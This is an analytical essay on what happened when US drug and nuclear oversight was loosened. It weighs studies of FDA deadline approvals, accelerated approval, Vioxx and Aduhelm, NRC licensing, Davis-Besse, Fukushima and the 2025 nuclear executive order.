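Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies paid a fee with each application, and in return the FDA promised to decide on most applications within a fixed time. By 1997, according to *Deadline Effects in Regulatory Drug Review* (Carpenter, Bowers and colleagues, 2007), the agency had to act on 90 percent of standard applications within 12 months, and on 90 percent of priority applications, for drugs that promised a major advance, within six. After Congress renewed the law in 1997, the standard deadline fell in stages to 10 months.

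The law did not require the FDA to approve anything, since the agency could meet a deadline by rejecting a drug or asking for more data. But the fees expire every five years unless Congress renews them, so the FDA risked losing the money that paid its staff if it kept missing its targets. The FDA's drug center grew from 1,041 employees in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005. By 2008, fees covered about half of the $680 million the agency spent on reviewing new drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*.

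This makes the law only partly a rollback. The money alone would have let reviewers do the same work sooner, whereas a deadline without it would have forced them to do less work on each drug. Congress introduced both at once, so comparing the years before and after 1992 can't separate their effects.

Unlike most advocates of a rollback, supporters of this law promised a measurable result, and reviews did become faster. They took an average of 33 months in 1991 and 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026) puts the median today at 12 months for standard drugs and eight for priority ones. It also reports that 70 percent of new medicines reached patients abroad first in 1992, whereas about 70 percent are now approved first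 in the United States. The Chamber is a business lobby that wants Congress to renew the fees, and its comparison of a 1992 average with a current median exaggerates the improvement because a few very slow reviews raise an average. Even so, the drug lag critics complained about in the 1970s has largely reversed.

### Approvals just before the deadline

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter suspected that reviewers in a hurry make mistakes. If so, drugs the FDA approved in the last weeks before a deadline should later have more safety problems than those approved at other times. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn published a test of this in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in March 2008. They counted a drug as having a severe problem if its maker later withdrew it for safety reasons or if it acquired a black-box warning, the FDA's most serious label warning. They reported such problems in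 14 percent of the drugs approved just before a deadline and 3 percent of the others.

The FDA disputed the figures almost immediately. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reported that the agency could not replicate them, and that a deputy director of its drug center said the vast majority of new drugs are approved at or just before the deadline. If that is right, approval near the deadline is normal.

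Carpenter published a correction that July. He admitted leaving out four or five black-box warnings, but said the FDA's records were missing many too. He also released his raw data and a 151-page memo. The revised rates were 15 percent for 88 drugs approved near the deadline and 5 percent for 226 others, so the gap shrank from nearly fivefold to threefold. About 13 of the 88 drugs had problems, compared with the four expected at the 5 percent rate. The dispute is over roughly nine drugs in 13 years, although one widely used drug can injure thousands of people.

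Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues extended this work in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2011), first checking whether deadlines changed when drugs were approved. Once the six-month deadline applied, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth, and the approval rate fell sharply after the deadline. Drugs submitted before 1992 showed no such peak.

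They then compared 337 drugs that the FDA approved between 1993 and 2007, adjusting for the disease, the drug's novelty and the company's experience. For drugs approved in the two months before a deadline, the odds of a later black-box warning were 3.3 times as high as for other drugs, and the odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.9 times as high. The second figure is much less certain, because companies withdraw so few drugs.

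Their explanation concerns the last stage of a review, when officials consult outside advisers and settle the wording of the label. FDA staff told government inspectors in 2003 that deadlines made them rush to finish labels. Drugs reviewed under deadlines were also less likely to go before an advisory committee. If this is the main cause, many of the later problems were risks that belonged on the original label, and reviewers might have included them if they had had a few more weeks. That is a less serious failure than approving a drug that should never have been sold, but it still harms patients who would have avoided the drug if their doctors had known the risks.

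### Comparing drugs from before and after the law

Carpenter's method compares drugs within the deadline era, so it cannot show whether the law made drugs riskier overall. Frank and colleagues (2014), in *Era of faster FDA drug approval has also seen increased black-box warnings*, compared drugs approved before and after the 1992 law. After up to 16 years on the market, the later drugs had 26.7 new black-box warnings or withdrawals per 100 drugs, against 21.2 for the earlier ones, an increase of about a quarter. Frank and colleagues said they could not establish that the law had caused the increase.

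In *The Risk We Bear* (2008), the economist Mary Olson studied reports of harm instead of regulators' decisions. She found that drugs with shorter reviews had more reports of serious reactions, including ones that led to hospital stays or deaths. Her results agree with Carpenter's and Frank's, but her data depend on doctors and companies, who report only a small share of reactions.

Other economists found no significant effect on safety. *Industry Funding of the FDA* (Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues, 2005) found no significant difference in the share of drugs withdrawn for safety reasons before and after the law. *Do Faster Food and Drug Administration Drug Reviews Adversely Affect Patient Safety?* (Grabowski and Wang, 2008) found no significant link between the length of a drug's review and serious reactions to it, after allowing for how widely each drug was used.

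### Why the studies disagree

The teams disagree partly because they counted different things. Withdrawals are rare. *Timing of New Black Box Warnings and Withdrawals for Prescription Medications* (Lasser, Allen and colleagues, 2002) found 16 among 548 drugs approved from 1975 to 1999. If the FDA approved 300 drugs before a change in the law and 300 after it, and the true risk of withdrawal rose by a quarter, from 4 percent to 5 percent, we would expect 12 withdrawals in the first group and 15 in the second. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more often than not. So Berndt and colleagues' result is compatible both with no increase in risk and with the increase that Frank and colleagues found.

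Lasser and colleagues found that half of all drug withdrawals happened within two years of launch, but it took seven years for half of all label changes and withdrawals combined to occur. A study that follows drugs for only a few years will miss many warnings.

Comparisons of two eras have a different problem, because the FDA itself changed. It started a new system for collecting reports of side effects in 1993, and after 2004 it was under heavy pressure to warn the public about risks. Drugs from the later period might have received more warnings even if they were no more dangerous. Carpenter's comparison avoids this problem because all his drugs faced the same vigilance, but it is reliable only if the two groups were otherwise alike. A drug that missed its first deadline often went back to the company for more work, which may have made it safer or improved its label, and that would be a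 benefit of the longer review. Carpenter also counted time from the first submission, but the FDA sets a new deadline when a company resubmits an application. Some of his "other" drugs may therefore also have been approved close to a deadline, which could explain why the FDA counted so many more deadline approvals than he did.

Deadlines quite likely caused some extra safety problems, mostly through rushed labels. The evidence that the 1992 law made new drugs as a whole more dangerous is weaker. None of these studies measures what patients gained by getting the drugs earlier.

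### Life-years gained and lost

Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) compared the fee law's benefits and harms in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*. They estimated that consumers and companies gained $14 billion to $31 billion because the law brought drugs to market sooner, and converted this into 140,000 to 310,000 life-years. They also calculated an extreme upper limit of 56,000 life-years lost to drugs that were submitted under the first two versions of the law and later withdrawn for safety reasons. On these figures, the law did 2.5 to 5.5 times as much good as harm.

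The life-years gained were calculated from a dollar figure, at $100,000 per year of life, not by counting patients who survived. The dollar figure comes from drug sales, so it counts sales of a useless drug as a benefit, as Peltzman's study of the 1962 law did. The estimated loss is probably too high for the withdrawn drugs, but it omits harm from drugs that stayed on the market without a warning they needed. Counting useless sales and omitting this harm both make the law look better than it was, though these errors would have to be large to reverse the result. Carpenter and colleagues, whose findings critics of the law cite most often, also accepted that its net benefits may have been positive.

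### Vioxx and the 2007 law

In May 1999 the FDA approved Merck's arthritis painkiller Vioxx after a six-month priority review. It was easier on the stomach than older painkillers, and about 20 million Americans took it. Merck withdrew it in September 2004, after a trial found that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes. The FDA scientist David Graham and his colleagues later estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

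A slower review of Vioxx might have found little more than the fast one did. In the trial that led to the drug's withdrawal, patients taking it had 1.5 heart attacks, strokes or similar events per 100 patients a year, compared with 0.78 for those on a placebo. At those rates, a six-month trial with 1,000 patients in each group would produce seven or eight cases on the drug and about four on the placebo, a difference too small to tell from chance. Only longer or much larger trials could have exposed the risk before approval, and patients who needed a gentler painkiller would have had to wait for the results.

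By mid-2000, after Vioxx had been approved, a large trial had shown that patients taking it had four to five times as many heart attacks as patients taking naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart, so the trial was no evidence that Vioxx harmed it. Merck made this no-evidence argument when Vioxx was already in millions of homes and the burden of proof had passed from the company to the regulator. The FDA could not order a company to change a label, and it spent well over a year on the question before new wording appeared in April 2002. The medical journal that published the trial later found that the paper had left out three heart attacks among patients taking Vioxx.

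Congress responded with the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007, which lets the FDA order new studies and label changes after approval and restrict who may prescribe or receive a risky drug. The act also required the agency to build a system for searching the health records of 100 million people for signs of harm. The original fee law had barred the agency from spending fees on drugs already on the market, so faster reviews came with no extra money for finding mistakes. The 2007 act, which also renewed the fees, removed that limit.

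Congress kept the drug deadlines after a disaster, unlike the laws on aircraft delegation, and strengthened the regulator's ability to correct its errors. That was probably the better remedy for a harm that appears only after years of use.

### Approval on a substitute measure

Accelerated approval began in response to the AIDS epidemic, when patients were dying faster than companies could run trials. Trials usually compare how long patients live or how well they feel, which can take years. Under accelerated approval, the FDA can instead accept a surrogate measure, which is quicker to observe and reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. For HIV drugs, this was the number of certain immune cells in the blood, and later the amount of virus. The company may then sell the drug but has to run another trial to confirm that patients benefit. If that trial fails, the FDA can withdraw the approval.

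The surrogate endpoints proved reliable for HIV. In late 1995 the agency approved the first of the protease inhibitors, a new class of drugs, about three months after the company applied. Combined with older drugs, protease inhibitors helped cut the American death rate from HIV by almost half in 1997. A one-year delay would have caused many thousands more deaths, and this is one of the clearest cases in which the cost-of-caution argument was right.

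Surrogates can also mislead. Doctors in the 1980s gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because patients with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. Two of these drugs improved the surrogate, irregular heartbeats, but increased deaths. In a later large trial, 63 of 755 patients taking them died, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo.

Most accelerated approvals now go to cancer drugs, usually because tumors shrank or took longer to grow. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, followed 46 cancer uses approved this way from 2013 to 2017. After more than five years, only 20 had shown longer life or better quality of life in a confirming trial. The FDA had converted 29 to full approval, so at least nine of those lacked such evidence. Companies had withdrawn ten, and seven were still waiting for results.

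The other 26 drugs did not necessarily fail. Patients whose cancer returns often switch to the new drug during a trial, which makes it hard to show a difference in survival, and some patients value extra months without a growing tumor even if they live no longer. But patients and insurers spent years paying for drugs with severe side effects and no proof of what most people would call a benefit. One AIDS activist who had fought for speed told the journalist Philip Hilts that the movement had unleashed toxic drugs without good data on whether they worked.

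### Aduhelm

Aduhelm, Biogen's Alzheimer's drug, tested how far the FDA would go in relying on surrogate measures. Biogen stopped two large trials in 2019 because they seemed bound to fail. It then analyzed more data and argued that a high dose had slowed patients' decline in one trial but not the other. In November 2020, ten of the FDA's eleven outside advisers voted that the successful trial was not enough evidence of effectiveness, and the eleventh was uncertain.

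The FDA approved the drug the following June anyway, using accelerated approval. It did so because Aduhelm removed amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's, and the agency considered this reasonably likely to help patients. Three advisers resigned. The FDA gave Biogen until 2030 to finish a trial to confirm the drug's benefit. Biogen set the price at $56,000 a year and later halved it. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, refused to pay for the drug outside clinical trials, so few patients ever received it. Biogen dropped it in 2024.

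In late 2022 a large trial showed that a second amyloid drug, Leqembi, modestly slowed patients' decline, and the FDA granted it accelerated approval in January 2023. The surrogate may therefore have had some value. The objection to Aduhelm's approval is that the FDA relied on a surrogate when it already had two trials that measured the benefit directly and had conflicting results.

Congress tightened the rules in December 2022. The FDA may now require the confirming trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval. Companies must report on the trial's progress every six months, and the agency can use a quicker procedure to withdraw a drug whose trial fails. The earlier procedure was slow. Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, failed its confirming trial in 2019 but stayed on sale until April 2023. The new law keeps the shortcut but addresses its main weakness, which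 is that a company already selling a drug has little reason to hurry a trial that could end the sales.

### Right to Try

The Right to Try Act of 2018 lets patients with life-threatening diseases who have run out of approved treatments seek experimental drugs from companies without the FDA's permission. The drugs need only have passed an early safety trial. Supporters said that red tape was keeping dying people from drugs that might save them. When he signed the act, President Trump talked about saving hundreds of thousands of lives.

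Very few patients seem to have used the act. The FDA's yearly summaries listed only a dozen or so drugs in the first few years. Drug companies were more often the obstacle than the FDA, which already ran a program for such patients and approved about 99 percent of requests, within hours in an emergency. Companies may have little of a drug to spare and worry that a death would damage its prospects. The act does not require companies to provide a drug or insurers to pay for it.

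There is no sign of widespread harm either, which is unsurprising because the law is so rarely used. But companies report to the FDA only once a year, and the agency publishes little, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether the few patients who used it were helped or harmed. The rollback failed because its supporters misjudged what was causing the delay.

### Reviews in one or two months

In June 2025 FDA Commissioner Marty Makary offered vouchers to companies whose drugs served national priorities, such as affordability or American manufacturing. He promised voucher holders decisions in one to two months instead of ten to twelve. They could submit their data in stages and talk to reviewers more often. A council of senior officials discussed each drug, though the usual legal standard still applied.

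*FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the FDA had awarded 22 vouchers and approved 12 of the drugs, several at least eight months sooner than usual. One was the first gene therapy for inherited deafness. Another was a higher dose of the weight-loss drug Wegovy, for which a short review carries less risk because the agency already knew the drug well.

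Critics also complained that the program gave vouchers to companies that had met the president's demands, for example by cutting prices. Every company that pays the fee gets the same deadline, but officials choose who gets a voucher, so companies have a reason to please the government in ways unrelated to their drugs.

Reuters reported in November that the FDA had shelved the voucher program, having awarded no vouchers since Makary left in May. The health department says officials are still running and refining it. Career scientists now manage the timetable for the remaining drugs. The FDA approved one voucher drug, for pancreatic cancer, without involving the council and about as quickly as it usually approves breakthrough cancer treatments under its older procedures. At least some of the speed therefore did not depend on vouchers.

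Nobody can yet judge the safety of these drugs, because figures from Lasser and colleagues suggest that many warnings would take years to appear.

### One trial instead of two

The FDA traditionally wanted two convincing trials before it approved a drug. In *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, Prasad and Makary (2026) announced that one good trial plus supporting evidence, such as animal studies or data from similar drugs, would normally be enough.

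The change was smaller than it sounded, because Congress has allowed approvals based on one study since 1997, as Gibson Dunn's *One and Done* points out, and the FDA had often granted them for cancer and rare disease drugs. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) found that from 2017 the most common number of studies behind a new drug was already one.

The harm from dropping the second trial depends on how many of the drugs that companies test work. Suppose they test 2,000 drugs. A useless drug has a 2.5 percent chance of passing a trial (the FDA's usual limit), and an effective one has a 90 percent chance.

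| Drugs that work, out of 2,000 | Approved after one trial | Approved after two trials |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 900 effective, 25 useless | 810 effective, about 1 useless |
| 200 | 180 effective, 45 useless | 162 effective, about 1 useless |

If half the drugs work, the change lets through 90 more good drugs and 24 more useless ones, a trade many patients would accept. If only one in ten works, it lets through 18 more good drugs and 44 more useless ones. Supporting evidence should lower the number of useless drugs in both cases, and better evidence should lower it more. A single trial also exposes fewer patients to the drug, so it is less likely to reveal a rare side effect. BioSpace's *FDA’s One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution* quotes a specialist who made this point about drugs for diabetes and high cholesterol, which millions of people may take for decades.

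Prasad and Makary expected the one-trial default to produce a surge in drug development. Worst Pills, Best Pills, a consumer newsletter, objected that they cited no evidence for this. In *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026), former FDA officials expressed concern about how the agency had developed and announced the policy. A journal article is an odd place to make policy, because people outside the agency can't comment first and a successor can drop the policy as easily as it was made. In July 2026, RAPS's *Diamantas backtracks on Makary's policies issued in journal articles* reported that the acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, was retreating from policies made this way. The status of the one-trial default is now uncertain, although a December column in Clinical Supply Leader, *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply*, still advised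 companies to plan for it.

The FDA has also loosened its requirements for rare diseases, where the case for doing so is stronger because a treatment designed for one patient's mutation can't go through a trial with hundreds of people. In February 2026 the agency proposed a "plausible mechanism" route for such individualized therapies, and in October it followed with a new plan for reviewing rare-disease drugs in general. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Advances a Plausible Mechanism Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026) describes the February proposal.

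### Competition with China

The old drug lag is largely gone, and the newer worry is where companies do their research. Bilodeau (2026), in *HHS plan to speed drug research won’t remove ‘self-inflicted’ delays*, reported on Operation Trialblazer, a government plan to speed up American clinical trials, which are losing ground to China. According to RAPS's *HHS and FDA propose clinical trial reforms to expedite drug development*, the FDA has also proposed a pilot in which outside institutions would help companies develop and review the plans for a drug's first tests on people.

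That pilot would be a form of delegation, though a milder one than Boeing's if the institutions do not work for the company whose drug they examine. The competitor argument is more plausible for early trials than for approval, because a company can run its first tests in whichever country lets it start soonest but must satisfy the FDA to sell in America, wherever it did the research.

### Staff, leadership and the next fee law

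The FDA depends on its staff to meet review deadlines. In spring 2025 the health department cut about 3,500 FDA jobs, saying the cuts would spare reviewers and inspectors. The agency's leadership has since been unstable. Commissioner Makary resigned in May 2026, Diamantas replaced him temporarily, and in November the White House withdrew a nominee for the permanent post. On November 30 the health secretary named Sara Brenner acting commissioner (Gardner, 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner*).

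The fee law expires on September 30, 2027. The FDA and the industry have negotiated a new agreement to run until 2032, and the agency must send it to Congress by January 15, 2027, according to Akin's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward*. Hobbs (2026) described the deal in *Watchdog Wednesday* as the first in thirty years to be "shorter, cheaper, and lighter on hiring". The original agreement relied on added staff to speed up reviews, so a new one that kept the deadlines but paid for fewer new reviewers would be closer to a plain rollback.

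If Congress let the fees lapse, the FDA would lose a large part of its review budget and the companies would wait longer for decisions, so both want the fees renewed. An FDA official said in November that the midterm elections, which gave Democrats control of Congress, were unlikely to prevent renewal, according to RAPS's *FDA official expects user fee reauthorization despite midterm shakeup*. Hobbs expects the new majority to defend the agency's ordinary procedures more firmly and to hold more oversight hearings.

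## What happened when nuclear oversight was loosened?

The United States has about 95 operating power reactors and has had one severe reactor accident since the Nuclear Regulatory Commission began work in 1975. A core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. With so few cases, researchers can't compare nuclear rules the way they compare hundreds of drug approvals, so they rely on construction records, equipment failures, near misses and a disaster in Japan.

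### What the NRC licenses

Congress created the NRC by splitting up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted nuclear power and regulated it. The president appoints the NRC's five commissioners to staggered five-year terms with the Senate's consent. The NRC licenses reactors, fuel plants and many of the radioactive materials that hospitals and laboratories use, and it stations inspectors at every nuclear power plant.

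The traditional route to a reactor license has two steps. A company first applies for a construction permit with a preliminary design. NRC staff check whether the site is suitable and whether the reactor could shut down and stay cool after an accident such as a broken pipe. When the plant is nearly finished, the company applies for an operating license with the final design. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of experts independent of the staff, reviews the application at both steps, and opponents can ask for a hearing. Applicants pay for the staff's time by the hour.

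### Did licensing stop construction?

Critics of this system point out that a company had to spend billions of dollars before it knew whether it could run its plant. It paid interest on that money during any delay, and the rules could change during construction. After Three Mile Island, the NRC ordered many changes to unfinished plants, and reactors completed in the 1980s often took more than ten years to build.

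The Shoreham plant on Long Island was the extreme case. After Three Mile Island, the NRC required an emergency plan for the surrounding area, and the county refused to take part because it thought residents could not evacuate in time. The NRC granted a full license in 1989, but by then the owner had agreed with the state to close the plant. It had cost about $6 billion and never sold power commercially.

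President Trump made the critics' case in a 2025 executive order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. He wrote that the government authorized 133 since-completed reactors between 1954 and 1978, but that only two of the reactors the NRC has authorized since then have entered commercial operation.

Slower growth in electricity demand and high interest rates explain the timing at least as well as regulation does. American utilities later canceled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978, so the collapse in orders began before the NRC opened and five years before Three Mile Island. Electricity demand had been growing by about 7 percent a year, but growth slowed sharply after the 1973 oil crisis. Utilities had less need for large plants of any kind, and high interest rates made the most expensive ones hardest to justify.

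Safety rules were one reason American nuclear plants became more expensive. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) attributes more than half of the cost increase from 1976 to 1987 to indirect expenses, such as supervising workers. It also finds that the cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and that safety rules explained only part of that increase. Nobody can completely separate the causes, since some of the extra supervision existed to satisfy the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

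### The combined license at Vogtle and V.C. Summer

In 1989 the NRC introduced the combined license, a single approval to build and operate a reactor that a company gets before construction starts. Congress wrote it into law in 1992. Ideally the company uses a standard design that the NRC has already certified. The plant then has to pass several hundred agreed inspections and tests before the company can load fuel. Opponents lost most of their chance to contest a finished plant, but the NRC had to examine the complete design much earlier.

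Companies applied in March 2008 to build two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia and two at V.C. Summer in South Carolina. Both projects used Westinghouse's AP1000, which the NRC had first certified in 2006. The agency licensed them in February and March 2012, about four years after the applications.

Vogtle's owners expected to spend about $14 billion and to start the reactors in 2016 and 2017. The reactors entered service in July 2023 and April 2024, and the project cost about $35 billion. The owners of V.C. Summer abandoned the project in July 2017, four months after Westinghouse filed for bankruptcy. They had spent about $9 billion. Two executives of the main utility later went to prison for misleading people about the project's progress.

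The NRC was responsible for some of the delay. In 2009 it required new designs to withstand the impact of a large airliner, and Westinghouse had to rework the AP1000's outer building. The agency did not approve the revised design until the end of 2011. The combined license also made small changes harder, because it fixed many details in advance. In 2012 the reinforcing steel in Vogtle's foundation differed from the certified design, and the builders needed a license amendment before they could pour the concrete.

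But Vogtle fell seven years behind schedule after it was licensed, and licensing explains little of that delay. In its *Pathways to Commercial Liftoff* report on advanced nuclear power, the Energy Department blamed an incomplete design, inexperienced suppliers and an untrained workforce. Workers also had to redo electrical cabling after NRC inspectors found faults in it, but that was due more to bad work than to the rule that exposed it. China's first AP1000s finished more than four years late under a different regulator. Finland's Olkiluoto 3, which uses a European design, began regular operation about 14 years late.

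The combined license worked as its supporters had promised, and neither of Vogtle's finished reactors sat idle waiting for a second license. But as with Right to Try, supporters had overestimated how much of the problem it would solve. South Carolina had also loosened a financial review in 2007. A new state law let the utility charge customers for the reactors during construction and made it harder for officials to reject the costs later, so customers paid for reactors that never produced power.

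### Lighter inspection

In the late 1990s, utilities also complained that the NRC's ratings of operating plants were subjective and that its inspectors cited them for trivial matters. Pete Domenici, a New Mexico Republican, chaired the Senate subcommittee that set the agency's budget. In his book *A Brighter Tomorrow* (2004), he recalled telling the NRC's chairman in 1998 that he would cut the budget by about a third unless the agency changed its approach.

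In 2000 the NRC adopted the Reactor Oversight Process. Utilities report figures such as the number of unplanned shutdowns, and inspectors carry out a standard set of checks at every plant. The agency grades each problem by how much it raises the risk of damage to the reactor core, from green (very low) through white and yellow to red. Plants with only green results get the least inspection. The system is meant to send inspectors where the danger is greatest, but the NRC relies partly on the utilities' own reports to identify those plants.

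The safety record improved in this period. American reactors averaged roughly seven unplanned automatic shutdowns each in 1980 and fewer than one a year by 2000. Each shutdown stresses the equipment and could be the start of an accident. Reactors also generated 88 percent of their maximum possible output in 2000, up from 56 percent in 1980. But most of the improvement came before the new system began, under the inspections that the industry disliked. Utilities had also learned from Three Mile Island and set up their own organization to inspect one another's plants.

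### The hole at Davis-Besse

In August 2001 the NRC warned utilities that metal nozzles in the lids of some reactors could crack and leak. It wanted the plants at highest risk to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, which ran the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, asked to wait until its refueling shutdown at the end of March 2002. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant, but the agency compromised and let it run until February 16.

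When workers examined the reactor lid at Davis-Besse, they found that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of a football through about six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick, which was never designed for the purpose, still held back the high-pressure water. The NRC later estimated that the plant's condition had created about a 6 in 1,000 chance of core damage. Its new oversight system had rated every performance indicator at the plant green.

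The NRC's inspector general investigated the delay and reported in December 2002, in *NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel Head*, that the agency had let the plant keep running largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. He also found that the NRC seemed to have informally adopted "an unreasonably high burden of requiring absolute proof of a safety problem" before it would close a plant. The agency's own standard allowed it to act if it lacked reasonable assurance that the plant was safe. The FAA similarly kept the 737 MAX flying after its first crash. The NRC's chairman, Richard Meserve, rejected the inspector general's finding. The staff had estimated the risk before agreeing to the February date, but they did not know about the hole.

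The lighter inspections can't be the whole explanation, because the corrosion had probably begun before 2000 and the older system had missed it too. FirstEnergy had also misled the agency about its earlier inspections, and it paid $28 million in 2006 to avoid prosecution. The plant stayed closed for two years, and repairs and replacement power cost the company about $600 million, far more than it would have lost by shutting the plant down six weeks earlier.

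### Reactors under private owners

At about the same time, as states opened their electricity markets to competition, price-regulated utilities sold roughly half of the country's reactors to independent companies. Some legislators feared that the new owners would neglect safety to make money.

In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), the economist Catherine Hausman compared changes in safety at reactors that utilities had sold with changes over the same years at reactors they had kept, so that industry-wide improvements would not distort the result. Her measures included unplanned shutdowns, fires, serious violations and workers' radiation doses. Safety did not get worse after the sales, and on some measures it may have improved. Davis and Wolfram's *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (2012) had found that deregulation and consolidation raised reactors' output by about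 10 percent, mostly because owners kept them running for more of the year.

An owner that sells power on the open market earns nothing from a stopped reactor, and many of the faults that stop reactors are also dangerous, so the owners had a financial reason to prevent them. That reason disappears when the safe choice is to stop a reactor that seems to be running well, as at Davis-Besse. Hausman's measures also can't detect a small change in the chance of a meltdown. The sales changed ownership and markets while the NRC kept licensing and inspecting the plants, so her study provides little evidence about the effects of weaker oversight.

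### Japan's regulator before Fukushima

Japan's nuclear regulator was weak even though no recent campaign had loosened oversight. The regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactor cores melted. Japan's parliament appointed an independent commission, led by the physician Kiyoshi Kurokawa, to investigate. In its 2012 report, the commission called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, TEPCO.

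The commission found that the regulator and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami above the level of the site could cause a total loss of power, but the regulator did not order the company to prepare for one. In 1993, another official safety body considered whether plants should plan for a long power failure and asked the utilities to draft the explanation of why this was unnecessary. TEPCO resisted new rules partly because they might interrupt its operations and weaken its position in lawsuits.

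TEPCO also used a version of the argument that there was no evidence of danger. In 2008 its engineers calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 meters at Fukushima Daiichi, close to the height of the one that hit in 2011. Managers treated the figure as hypothetical and asked an engineering society to study the method. TEPCO reported the calculation to the regulator four days before the earthquake.

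Fukushima is the clearest case of regulatory capture in nuclear power, but it shows more about what a captured regulator can overlook than about what happens when a government loosens a sound review. Stricter rules would have cost TEPCO money and perhaps some months of output. After the accident, Japan's whole nuclear industry stopped for years, and Neidell and colleagues estimated that the resulting rise in electricity prices caused deaths. In 2012 the government replaced the regulator with one outside the ministry that had housed it.

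### Executive Order 14300

Trump signed Executive Order 14300 on May 23, 2025, along with three other orders on nuclear power. He made all three of the usual arguments: that the United States should lead the world in nuclear energy, that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's model of radiation risk lacked a sound scientific basis, and that the agency ignored the harm from other energy sources, such as air pollution. The pollution argument is weaker for a new design than for an existing reactor, because a new design might not produce power for a decade, by which time the alternative may be cleaner than coal.

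The order requires the NRC to decide within 18 months on any application to build and operate a new reactor, and within a year on any application to keep an existing one running. The NRC may pause these deadlines only if the applicant fails to do its part. A cap on hourly fees enforces the deadlines by preventing the agency from charging for extra time when a review runs long.

The 1992 drug law paid for extra reviewers, but Trump ordered staff cuts at the NRC, though he let the agency expand some functions, including the licensing of new reactors. He told it to rewrite all its regulations within 18 months, by November 23, 2026. A year after the order, the agency had 33 rules in progress, compared with its usual three to six a year, according to Nuclear News' *Nuclear EOs* (2026). An NRC official said that work that normally takes five to seven years would take about two.

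Another part of the order cut the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to its legal minimum and directed it to focus on issues that are "truly novel or noteworthy." In November 2026 the NRC issued a rule to carry this out (Newsroom America, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026). The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, supported the rule. In *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums*, an article for investors, Gayed (2026) counted 85 license renewals that would no longer need the committee's review. The public can comment until December 17.

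Experts may well have more useful work than reviewing the renewal of another familiar reactor, but it is hard to decide in advance what counts as novel. Boeing described MCAS as part of an existing function, and Davis-Besse was an ordinary reactor with good ratings.

### Is there a safe dose of radiation?

Trump also told the NRC to reconsider the linear no-threshold model, on which it bases its radiation limits. Under this model any dose, however small, adds to the risk of cancer, and the added risk is proportional to the dose. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, whose advice most countries follow, puts it at about 5 percent per sievert, the unit of radiation dose:

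added risk of fatal cancer = 0.05 × dose in sieverts

The NRC limits the dose a plant may give a member of the public to 1 millisievert a year. A dose at that limit would add a risk of 1 in 20,000. Natural sources give the average American about 3 millisieverts a year.

If 100,000 people each receive 1 millisievert of radiation, the linear no-threshold model predicts five extra cancer deaths. About 20,000 of them would die of cancer anyway, and chance alone can move that number by more than a hundred in either direction, so no study of them could detect the extra five. Critics of the model argue that cells repair small amounts of damage and that regulators are spending money to prevent deaths that may never happen. Its defenders reply that the extra deaths could be real even if no study can detect them.

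Researchers can get around part of this problem by following very large groups for decades. The best-known study of this kind is INWORKS, which covers nuclear workers in three countries. Richardson, Leuraud and colleagues (2023), in *Cancer mortality after low dose exposure to ionising radiation in workers in France, the United Kingdom, and the United States*, followed 309,932 workers whose employers had monitored their doses. Of these, 28,089 had died of solid cancers, which exclude leukemia. The death rate from these cancers rose by 52 percent per gray of accumulated dose, with a plausible range of 27 to 77 percent. For the radiation these workers mostly received, a gray is about the same as a sievert.

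Few workers received close to that dose. For someone who accumulated 20 milligrays over a career, the result implies a death rate from solid cancer about 1 percent higher than it would otherwise have been. When Richardson and colleagues looked only at workers below 100 milligrays, the estimated risk per unit of dose roughly doubled. That estimate is less precise and is compatible with risk rising in proportion to dose, but it is hard to reconcile with a safe threshold anywhere near 100 milligrays.

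Richardson and colleagues had no direct records of who smoked, although leaving out lung cancer made little difference to their results. They also could not measure the effect of the doses that people living near a plant receive, which are far below the workers' doses, so a threshold at that level remains possible. But Trump's claim that the model has no sound scientific basis is too strong.

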